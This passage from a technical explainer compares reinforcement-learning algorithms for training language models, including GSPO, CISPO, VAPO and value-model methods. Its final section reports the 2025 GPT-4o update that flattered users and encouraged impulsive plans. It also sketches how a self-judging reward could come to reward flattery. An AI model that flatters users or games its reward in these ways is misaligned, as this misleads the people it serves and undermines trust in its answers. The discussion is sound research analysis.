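$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log \rho_{i,t}\right)$$

The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without it, a few tokens could swing the ratio wildly, and answers of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. Training then maximizes

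$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\right]$$

with the same advantages as GRPO. Qwen set the limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 in its GRPO runs.

Suppose a correct answer has 1,000 tokens, and earlier updates have raised the sum of its token log-probabilities by 0.3. The whole answer is now 1.35 times as likely, but $s_i = e^{0.3/1000} = 1.0003$, which is within the upper limit, so the answer still contributes to the gradient. If the sum had risen by 0.5 instead, the answer would be 1.65 times as likely and $s_i$ would be 1.0005, which is above the limit, so all 1,000 tokens would lose their gradient. One token doubling in probability would be enough to cause this if the others stayed the same, because the logarithm of 2 is 0.69. Under GRPO, only that token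 would lose its gradient.

The limit applies to the average change in log-probability per token, so a longer answer can change more in total. The log-probability of a 10,000-token answer can rise by 4, which makes the answer about 55 times as likely, before clipping takes effect.

Leaving clipping aside, the gradients are

$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \rho_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})\right]$$

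$$\text{GSPO:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} s_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})\right]$$

The only difference is that GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, while GSPO gives all the tokens of an answer the same weight. Suppose half the tokens have become 10 percent more likely and the other half less likely by the same factor. GRPO weights them by 1.10 and 0.91. In GSPO the changes cancel, and every token gets a weight of 1. GRPO's weights can also become very uneven in wrong answers, because clipping there limits only decreases in probability, so a token that has become three times as likely counts three times as much as one whose probability hasn't changed.

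GRPO and GSPO have the same gradient on the first minibatch after sampling, so GSPO can make a difference only when a developer takes several updates per batch, or when the generation and training software compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

### Experts that change after an update

Qwen compared GSPO and GRPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and split each batch into four minibatches. With the same amount of computation and number of questions, GSPO reached higher training accuracy than GRPO and did better on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues say they tuned GRPO's clipping range carefully. The results are training curves for this one model, but they also say that Qwen used GSPO to train its latest Qwen3 models.

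Token ratios cause a particular problem in mixture-of-experts models, where a router chooses which sub-networks, called experts, process each token. In this 48-layer model, about 10 percent of the experts chosen for the same answer were different after each update. A token ratio then compares probabilities from two partly different networks, so it can jump even if the update barely changed what the model would write.

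Qwen's earlier solution was Routing Replay, which makes the updated policy reuse the experts that the old policy used for each token, much like the fix in DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen used it in the GRPO run because GRPO failed to train this model properly without it. Storing and reusing the routes takes extra memory and communication, and it can keep the model from using its full capacity. GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay. Zheng and colleagues explain that the model remains a competent language model whichever experts it uses, so the probability of the whole answer changes much less than the probabilities of single tokens.

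Developers usually recompute the probabilities of sampled answers with the training software, because the generation software gives slightly different values. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* suggests that GSPO might make this step unnecessary, because an average over the whole answer should be less sensitive to such differences.

Unexpectedly, GSPO learned more than GRPO from the same data, even though clipping excluded about a hundred times as large a share of its tokens. GSPO's narrow clipping limits make the high share plausible. If each token's log-ratio fluctuated independently by 0.01, the average over 1,000 tokens would fluctuate by about 0.0003, which is about as far as the limits allow in either direction. Qwen takes the result as further evidence that GRPO's token gradients are noisy. Another possible explanation is that strict clipping itself helps, by stopping updates on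 answers whose probability has already moved.

### CISPO keeps every token

A month before GSPO, the Chinese company MiniMax had drawn almost the opposite lesson about clipping. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO failed to develop long reasoning in a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters. MiniMax traced the problem to words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning but which the base model rarely wrote. A rare token's probability can multiply in a single update, which puts the token outside the clipping range for the rest of the batch. MiniMax took 16 updates per batch, so such a token could miss 15 of them. Raising the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, did not help enough.

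MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, limits the token's weight and never removes its gradient. For each token it maximizes

$$\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where sg means that the optimizer treats the enclosed value as a fixed number. Suppose the first update raises the probability of "Wait" in a correct answer from 0.01 to 0.02. Its ratio is 2, so DAPO would exclude it from the remaining updates, whereas CISPO keeps raising its probability with a capped weight. The cap biases the gradient slightly but prevents extreme weights. Like DAPO, CISPO discards uniform groups, penalizes excessive length and has no KL penalty.

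The five algorithms differ as follows:

| Algorithm | Importance ratio | What clipping removes | Length term | Divides by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One per token | Single tokens | Each answer's length | Yes |
| Dr. GRPO | One per token | Single tokens | A constant | No |
| DAPO | One per token | Single tokens, with a higher upper limit | Total length of the group | Yes |
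| CISPO | One per token, capped | Nothing | Total length of the group | Yes |
| GSPO | One per answer | Whole answers | Each answer's length | Yes |

MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO by training Qwen2.5-32B on ByteDance's mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, CISPO did better than both after the same number of steps and matched DAPO's result in half the steps. The full reinforcement-learning run for MiniMax-M1 took three weeks on 512 GPUs, which cost about $535,000 to rent.

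CISPO excludes no tokens and GSPO excludes far more than GRPO, but each beat GRPO in its developer's own tests, so the share of excluded tokens cannot by itself explain which algorithm learns faster. The two companies used different models and numbers of updates, and neither tested the other's method. MiniMax also had to fix a mismatch in numerical precision between its generation and training software, which had kept the reward from rising. Such mismatches may cause some failures that look like faults in an algorithm.

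### Does the sequence ratio do the work?

Qwen's argument about single samples is weaker than it looks, because an importance-weighted estimate is correct on average even with one sample, and a batch averages over many answers. A token ratio is inexact because it ignores how the updates changed the probability of the rest of the answer. The exact weight is the raw ratio for the whole answer, which was 1.35 in the example. GSPO takes the thousandth root of that number, so its correction is not exact either.

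The root also brings the weight of an answer that stays in training close to 1, usually within a small fraction of a percent. Multiplying a gradient by 1.0003 changes almost nothing, so GSPO is close to REINFORCE with GRPO's advantages, plus a rule that drops an answer once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. If this is right, removing the weights and keeping the rule should make no difference.

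Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Qwen's parent company, Alibaba, tested this in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with GSPO's clipping rule, once with the sequence weights and once without, and the two learning curves mostly overlapped. Both runs left out the division by the standard deviation and used clipping limits twice as wide as Qwen's. The researchers call the result preliminary, and it covers only one model and one task, but it agrees with the arithmetic.

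Their theory gives a reason why the weights may be unnecessary. Suppose the aim of one round of training is to increase the reward without moving too far from the current policy $\pi_{\text{now}}$, with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. The best possible policy $\pi$ then satisfies, for any two answers to the same prompt,

$$r_1 - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_1 \mid x)} = r_2 - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

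One can train towards this condition by minimizing the sum of squared differences between its two sides over all pairs in a group. A single gradient step on that sum, starting from the current policy, is exactly REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline. The derivation doesn't require the answers to have been generated by the current policy, so no ratio appears.

This does not make old data safe. Yao and colleagues give an example with three possible actions, whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. An old policy chooses them 30, 60 and 10 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.58. Without ratios, the push on each action is its frequency times its advantage:

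| Action | Reward | Frequency | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.174 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.22 | +0.132 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | +0.42 | +0.042 |

Repeated updates on these data favour B over C, although C has the higher reward, because the old policy rarely tried C. Training needs a limit on how far the policy follows stale data, and Yao and colleagues argue that clipping provides it.

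Their experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics support this. GRPO performed almost the same with and without token ratios, while REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning in the version without ratios. The wider range caused instability only when the policy learned entirely from answers written by the initial model.

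These results count against Qwen's claim that GSPO succeeds because it applies importance sampling properly. GSPO may still help by removing GRPO's uneven token weights. The weights did no harm in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but that model has no experts to switch between, so its token ratios are probably much steadier. Running GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model with token clipping but without token weights would test this explanation directly.

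Qwen itself later gave a different account of the problem. In December 2025, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper with the same lead author as GSPO's, defended token ratios as an approximation. If each token ratio is $1+\delta_t$ and the $\delta_t$ are small, then

$$\prod_{t}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

and the gradient of the right-hand side is what a token-level method computes. For 1,000 tokens that each become 0.01 percent more likely, the exact product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. For the 1 percent increases in the earlier example, the approximation is only 11, far below the exact 21,000. On this account, token ratios work as long as the two policies stay close, and training fails when they drift apart. The July paper had called GRPO's objective "ill-posed".

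The December experiments again used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With one update per batch, a plain policy gradient was the most stable method, provided that a token ratio corrected for the difference between the generation and training software. Without that ratio, training quickly collapsed. Yao and colleagues' ratio corrected for an outdated policy instead, so the two results do not conflict. Qwen also deliberately enlarged the software mismatch by using 8-bit numbers for generation and 16-bit numbers for training.

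With two or more updates per batch, the token-level method needed both clipping and Routing Replay. Qwen tested two versions of Routing Replay. Reusing the experts that the training software selects for the old policy worked better with two updates per batch, while reusing those that the generation software had selected worked better with four or eight. DeepSeek-V3.2 also uses the second version. Both versions make training more stable but add some bias, because they force the updated policy to use experts it might no longer select. With one update per batch, when training is already more stable, Routing Replay brought no gain.

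Zheng, Lin and colleagues clipped single tokens in these experiments, said that this had worked well enough, and left whole-answer clipping for future work. The study shows that Qwen could train a mixture-of-experts model stably with token ratios, but not which approach is better, because they did not run GSPO. They also warn that CISPO may be unstable because it never removes a token's gradient, but they tested only their own algorithm without clipping, not CISPO.

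GSPO has not made Routing Replay obsolete. *PR2* (June 2026) tries to improve it by predicting how the router will change during upcoming updates, so that the stored routes go out of date more slowly.

### GSPO's own length bias

GSPO's gradient still contains the factor $1/|y_i|$ that Liu, Chen and colleagues had criticized in GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the factor does more damage in GSPO. It encourages short correct answers and long wrong ones, and in GRPO these two effects roughly balance. GSPO excludes far more answers from the update, and more of the excluded answers are wrong because its lower limit is tighter than its upper one. Correct answers then dominate the update, and the policy learns to write shorter answers.

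The researchers, at the Chinese company Meituan, saw this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images. With every other setting equal, its answers grew longer under GRPO and shrank sharply under GSPO. But when the team added ByteDance's mathematics problems, which require longer reasoning, answers grew under GSPO too.

Their algorithm, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term in GSPO's objective by the answer's length, which cancels the factor. The results for text models were:

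| Model | Measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | AIME 2024 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Average answer length, in tokens | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 76.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 59.2 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Average answer length, in tokens | 6,757 | 11,014 |

On six tests with images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 44.0 with GRPO, 43.6 with GSPO and 45.6 with LUSPO. GSPO's advantage over GRPO on a large mixture-of-experts model thus did not carry over to this small model without experts. However, Liu, Yin and colleagues set GSPO's clipping limits at 0.998 and 1.0025, more than six times as far from 1 as Qwen's, so their GSPO runs excluded answers less readily than they would have with Qwen's limits. A better-tuned GSPO might have scored higher. They were also testing their own method, LUSPO, just as the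 developers of Dr. GRPO, DAPO, CISPO and GSPO tested theirs.

Qwen's December experiments provided further evidence against dividing by length. Adding the division to the plain policy gradient left training stable but lowered test scores, and Zheng, Lin and colleagues omitted it from their own algorithm.

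## Why did ByteDance bring the value model back?

By early 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had trained models to reason at length without a value model, and in March ByteDance did the same with DAPO. That month another ByteDance team (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) argued in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that value models had been dismissed too soon. They traced PPO's failure on long chains of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, to two common settings. They called their corrected version value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). In April ByteDance extended it into VAPO, expecting that assigning credit to individual tokens would improve a policy more than scoring the whole answer once.

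### Why PPO's answers got shorter

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of written-out reasoning, then trained it with PPO on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. As was usual, the value model began as a copy of a reward model, and λ was 0.95. The answers soon became much shorter, and accuracy on AIME problems fell. The automatic check was unlikely to favour short answers, so the team examined the advantages and found that they were too high for tokens near the start of an answer.

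The cause was starting the value model as a copy of the reward model, which badly underrates unfinished answers, as in the earlier summarization example. The value model's predictions therefore tend to rise as the answer gets longer, whether or not the new tokens are any good, and each token gets credit for the rise it causes.

Yuan and colleagues say that this makes the policy favour early tokens and therefore write less. To see how that could happen, suppose the value model's prediction rises steadily from −5 to 0 over a 1,000-token answer, reaching −4 after 200 tokens. If the policy stops there with a wrong answer, it receives a reward of −1, 3 higher than predicted, so the token that ends the answer gets an advantage of +3. If the policy continues, each new token raises the prediction by 0.005. With λ at 0.95, these rises add up to an advantage of only about 0.1, and the final reward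 is too far away to have a noticeable effect. Training therefore favours stopping early with a wrong answer over continuing to a correct one.

With λ at 1, the same false prediction would do much less harm. Continuing would earn an advantage of +5 if the final answer was correct and +3 if it was wrong, so stopping early with a wrong answer would not be favored over continuing. The collapse in this example requires both a badly wrong value model and a λ below 1.

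A low λ also slows the value model's recovery if PPO uses it to compute the value model's training targets. The final reward then shrinks to about 0.006 of its size 100 tokens before the end of the answer, as it does in the policy's advantages. The rest of the target is the value model's own predictions for later tokens, which have the same bias, so corrections spread backwards from the end of the answer by only about 20 tokens at a time.

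### Value pretraining and two settings of λ

VC-PPO's first correction is to train the value model before the policy. While the policy stays fixed and generates answers, the value model learns to predict their final rewards, with λ set to 1. Its error fell quickly at first, as the predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues believe that in the slower phase the value model was learning which tokens help. Policies reached 20.6 percent on AIME after 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 percent after 100 and 25.1 percent after 150. The team suspects the longest run overfitted. Value pretraining also stopped answer length from collapsing.

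The second correction, decoupled GAE, keeps λ at 1 for the value model's targets but uses a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With λ at 1, the value model learns from the full final reward at every token. These targets are noisy, but the value model can average over many of them. Noise in the advantages goes directly into the policy's updates, and the lower λ reduces it. The lower λ also lets the value model's errors bias those updates, so the method depends on making the errors small.

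In runs with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, the AIME scores were:

| Algorithm | AIME accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

The team also varied the policy's λ while keeping the value model's at 1. AIME accuracy was 34.3 percent with λ at 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. The run with λ at 1 matched the run without decoupled GAE on three of the four reported measures, so both probably used λ = 1 for the policy and the value model. If so, comparing the runs with and without decoupled GAE shows that a lower λ helped the policy, but not how much a low λ harms a pretrained value model.

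VC-PPO scored 48.8 percent on AIME 2024 with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, compared with 38.9 percent for GRPO. The two were almost equal on science questions (48.8 against 49.4) and programming (12.8 against 12.6). VC-PPO solved 73.3 percent of the AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts, one problem more than GRPO's 70.0 percent. Most of VC-PPO's lead therefore came from solving the same problems more reliably.

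### A λ that depends on answer length

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a paper by an overlapping ByteDance team, kept both corrections but objected to using one policy λ for answers of every length. The advantage of a token depends mainly on what happens within the next $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens. With λ at 0.95, this window is 20 tokens, which is a fifth of a 100-token answer but only 0.2 percent of a 10,000-token one. VAPO instead makes the window a fixed share $\alpha$ of the answer's length $l$:

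$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

ByteDance set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which gives:

| Answer length, in tokens | λ | Window, in tokens | Weight of a change 100 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 5 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.82 |

The formula sets λ to 0.95, the old setting, for a 400-token answer. Longer answers get a higher λ, so the value model's predictions bias their advantages less, while shorter answers get a lower λ, which makes their advantages less noisy.

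Even so, the final reward has almost no direct effect on the start of a long answer. Its weight at the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20}$, or two billionths, however long the answer is, so VAPO still relies on the value model to carry information about the result back to the early tokens.

The other four parts come from earlier algorithms. VAPO uses DAPO's raised upper clipping limit and its equal weighting of tokens. Like GRPO, it samples several answers per question, with 16 answers to each of 512 questions instead of one to each of 8,192. It also adds a small loss, taken from a 2018 method called self-imitation learning, that trains the policy to reproduce its own correct answers.

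### What the VAPO experiment found

ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B without any prior fine-tuning and tested it on AIME 2024, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. It then removed VAPO's seven changes one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| DeepSeek's GRPO run | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
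| VAPO without the higher clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal token weights | 53 |
| VAPO without the extra loss on correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without several answers per question | 55 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The PPO run again collapsed into short answers with no reasoning, and VAPO without value pretraining failed in the same way. The seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice VAPO's 55-point lead over PPO, so the changes depend on one another. The table is good evidence that value pretraining and separate λ settings are essential to this version of PPO.

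Three runs of the full method all reached peak scores between 60 and 61, and none crashed. VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60 percent as many training steps, though each VAPO step also updates a value model. VAPO's answers grew longer than DAPO's. Its entropy ended lower, which can limit exploration, but ByteDance saw little harm to the final score.

The table is weaker evidence that the value model explains the lead over DAPO. The two algorithms differ in other ways, including the extra loss on correct answers, which added 6 points to VAPO's score. ByteDance could have tested the value model directly by replacing it with a group average in VAPO, but did not. It also took DAPO's score from the earlier paper.

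The main comparison covers one base model and one test of 30 problems, so a 10-point lead amounts to three problems. ByteDance was also comparing its own methods. Results for the same algorithm vary widely between teams. On this base model, GRPO scored 30 percent in DAPO's first run, 38.9 percent in the VC-PPO comparison and 47 percent at DeepSeek, although the training data and starting points were not all the same. ByteDance says in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) that two runs of a reasoning model can differ by as much as 10 points. Three runs of VAPO gave similar scores, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its lead, but the paper reports no repeat runs for DAPO.

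*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (Shao, Cheng et al., May 2025) raised theoretical doubts about VAPO, asking whether a value model can judge reasoning unlike anything in its training, whether the formula for λ is optimal or just well tuned, and how the seven changes interact. The first question matters most, because a value model that underrates an unfamiliar but sound approach can teach the policy to avoid it. The paper wrongly describes DAPO as a method for learning from human preferences without a reward model. Its questions are worth testing, but it offers no proofs or experiments, and so no evidence that VAPO fails in any of these ways.

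*Seed1.5-Thinking* describes ByteDance's use of the same approach beyond the 32-billion-parameter experiment, in a much larger mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active. Its training included value pretraining, separate λ settings and the length-adaptive formula, along with DAPO's practice of discarding questions that the policy always or never solves. The model scored 86.7 percent on AIME 2024, though that score reflects its data, size and fine-tuning as well as the algorithm.

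### Open-Reasoner-Zero's simpler PPO

StepFun, another Chinese AI company, and Tsinghua University made PPO work on the same base model with far fewer changes. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary PPO with λ at 1, a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer, and no KL penalty. Its value model started as a copy of the base language model with a random output layer, without value pretraining.

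The resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 percent on AIME 2024 after a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's GRPO run, which scored 47.0. It was also slightly ahead on a set of 500 competition problems (92.2 against 91.6) and on graduate-level science questions (55.5 against 55.0). DeepSeek has not released its training data, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the result shows that PPO does not always collapse on long reasoning, even without ByteDance's corrections.

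The earlier example suggests why. The new value model's predictions were meaningless at first, but with λ at 1 they served only as a baseline and could not bias the policy's updates. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues tried λ at 0.95, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer length became unstable. In DeepSeek's earlier comparison with GRPO, PPO had also done better with λ at 1.

Yet in the VC-PPO experiments a policy λ of 1 did worse than 0.95 or 0.99. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Open-Reasoner-Zero used 8,192 answers for each policy update (64 for each of 128 questions), while VAPO used 512. Averaging over 16 times as many answers removes much of the noise that a lower λ is meant to reduce. ByteDance's corrections may therefore matter most when each update uses fewer answers.

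### Does a value model raise the ceiling?

*VAPO* claims that methods with a value model have a "higher performance ceiling" if developers can train that model well. One small error can ruin a long chain of reasoning, and a value model can direct the penalty to that error. The paper adds that a value model can make updates less noisy and apply what it learned from one answer to others.

The first point is weaker than it seems because, as the calculation for Kimi k1.5 showed, a whole-answer score discourages an error as much on average as an accurate value model does. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) similarly derives that, with large groups, GRPO's expected update for a question has the same direction as an update with a value model. In theory, then, the benefit of an accurate value model is less noise, which larger batches can also provide.

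Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested this trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They approximate how closely an update from $B$ answers points along the true policy gradient as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}$$

Here $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the agreement that would remain with unlimited samples. An agreement of 1 means the same direction. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, because its value model reduces noise but is somewhat biased, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 answers, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.30. The two score equally at 1,500 answers, and with 10,000, PPO scores 0.80 and GRPO 0.95. In this example, the value model lowers the maximum agreement but brings PPO closer to that maximum when data are scarce.

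The language-model runs broadly followed this pattern. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers. With batches of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO tied with or beat every version of PPO, though PPO with a high λ stayed level with it.

VAPO's lead fits these results, since its updates used 512 answers and long reasoning makes the gradient noisier. But ByteDance tested only that batch size, so its experiment cannot show whether VAPO would still lead with larger batches. Wei and colleagues' longest mathematics answers had 4,096 tokens, so their study does not answer that question for very long reasoning either.

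### Value models for long agent tasks

The case for a value model is stronger when each attempt takes a lot of time and compute. An AI agent may run commands, read the results and revise its plan dozens of times before it receives a single reward. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task to compute an advantage, while PPO can learn from one.

Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per attempt. PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 attempts, and the two tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less computation. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and PPO's value models had access to the hidden tests that graded the task. PPO's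 advantage might be smaller with an ordinary value model, which lacks that access.

Some developers have returned to value models for this kind of work. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT Team, describes a coding agent trained with PPO and a value model, which the team used to get more stable and detailed feedback on long tasks. The agent ranked second to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software projects. The team also built over 100,000 test environments and trained several specialist models, so it is hard to tell from the ranking how much PPO contributed.

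Other researchers are changing what the value model predicts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, estimate a value only after each complete action, such as a search, and give all the action's tokens the same advantage. They argue that this suits agents because an agent's surroundings change only when it completes an action. In their tests, CAPO outperformed other common algorithms on multi-step questions, searches for academic papers and text-based worlds. *SPPO* (2026) questions whether PPO's instability comes from dividing an answer into tokens at all. As Wei and colleagues describe it, SPPO uses a value model only to set a baseline for the whole answer, so it needs just one answer per question.

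*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) keeps the finer-grained credit assignment but replaces the usual value model with one that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The paper says PPO-style methods have "fallen out of favor" because accurate value models are difficult and expensive to train. Wei and colleagues likewise report that open-source developers largely abandoned value models after DeepSeek-R1, although interest has since revived. DeepSeek still used GRPO in 2026 for the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4.

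Finer credit is also possible without training a value model. *TRCA* (2026) describes two methods for agents, both of which build on group comparisons. GiGPO finds points where several attempts reached the same situation and compares what the agent did next. GraphGPO combines the attempts into a map of situations and credits each step according to how it connects to a successful end. GiGPO's step-level comparison depends on situations recurring, which may be rare when an agent has many possible actions.

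## Has any laboratory reported that a new algorithm changed its model's dispositions?

In the reports in the table below, no laboratory credits a new algorithm with changing a disposition, meaning a behavioural tendency that shows across many situations, such as flattery, deception or willingness to help with harmful requests. The laboratories that changed their algorithms gave technical reasons, such as memory, stability and benchmark scores. The comparisons in most of these reports could not have detected a change in disposition, because they covered only test scores and how training went.

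### What the comparisons measured

| Switch | Reason given | What the developers measured | Any disposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: PPO added after supervised fine-tuning (InstructGPT) | Two earlier projects had used PPO | Human preferences, truthfulness, toxicity, language tests | Yes, but against no other reinforcement-learning algorithm |
| Cohere researchers: PPO to REINFORCE and RLOO | Simpler training without a value model | Reward, GPT-4's preferences, answer length | Only helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4 |
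| Moonshot AI: no value model (Kimi k1.5) | Efficiency and freer exploration | Learning speed compared with ReST | No |
| DeepSeek: PPO to GRPO | Memory, and values that are hard to learn | Accuracy on mathematics | No |
| ByteDance: GRPO to DAPO | Falling entropy and low scores | AIME 2024, entropy, answer length | No |
| MiniMax: GRPO to CISPO | Clipping removed rare but useful tokens | AIME 2024 | No |
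| Qwen: GRPO to GSPO | Unstable training and collapse | Training reward, AIME 2024, two programming tests, share of clipped tokens | No |
| ByteDance: PPO to VAPO | Finer credit and a higher ceiling | AIME 2024, answer length, reward, entropy | No |
| DeepSeek: revised GRPO (V3.2) | Stability | Stability, without published figures | None reported with the changes |

A "No" in the last column means that the developers reported no such measurement when they compared the algorithms, so the model's dispositions may still have changed.

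Qwen's switch from GRPO to GSPO is an important case because Qwen used GSPO to train released models, the Qwen3 series. But Zheng and colleagues do not compare how models trained with each algorithm treat users or respond to harmful requests.

The measurements in *VAPO* include answer length and entropy, which describe the model's behaviour in a broad sense, but neither measures a disposition. Suppose training raises the rate at which a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim from 5 percent to 95 percent. The entropy of that choice is about 0.20 nats both before and after, because entropy measures how predictable the choice is, not which option the model prefers.

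DeepSeek's latest report, *DeepSeek-V4*, covers a wider range of tasks, with evaluation headings for standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding agents. Its contents page lists no safety evaluation. For tasks without an automatic check, DeepSeek no longer uses a reward model that returns a single number. Instead, the policy itself judges answers against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. This change may matter more for dispositions than a new way of computing advantages.

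DeepSeek says that this makes the scores robust and requires few human annotations. It also lets the reward change as the policy changes. If the policy's judgement drifted towards flattering answers, for example, its scores could start to reward flattery. This risk comes from the source of the reward, so it would exist with PPO, GSPO or GRPO.

### What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish extensive safety tests but say much less about their algorithms. In its system card for o1 (2024), OpenAI mentions only large-scale reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason in a chain of thought. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) lists human feedback, training on chosen character traits, and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. In its report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), Google mentions verifiable rewards, rewards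 from other models, and algorithmic changes that made long training runs more stable, but does not describe those changes.

None of the three documents names the algorithm. If two versions of one of these models behave differently, an outsider cannot tell whether the algorithm changed between them, let alone whether that change caused the difference.

### Truthfulness and toxicity in InstructGPT

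OpenAI measured dispositions when it introduced PPO for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. InstructGPT also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text.

InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's only when the prompt asked it to be respectful. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. This looks more like an improvement in following instructions than a general tendency to avoid toxic language.

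Ouyang and colleagues attribute the improvements to training on human feedback as a whole. Like the contractors' preferences, these comparisons with GPT-3 do not isolate PPO's effect, so they do not show whether another algorithm would have made the model more or less truthful.

### Sycophancy and reward hacking

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. This tendency, called sycophancy, is a disposition because it appeared across many kinds of conversation.

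In May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the model's memory of earlier conversations could make the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI did not mention a change of algorithm. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

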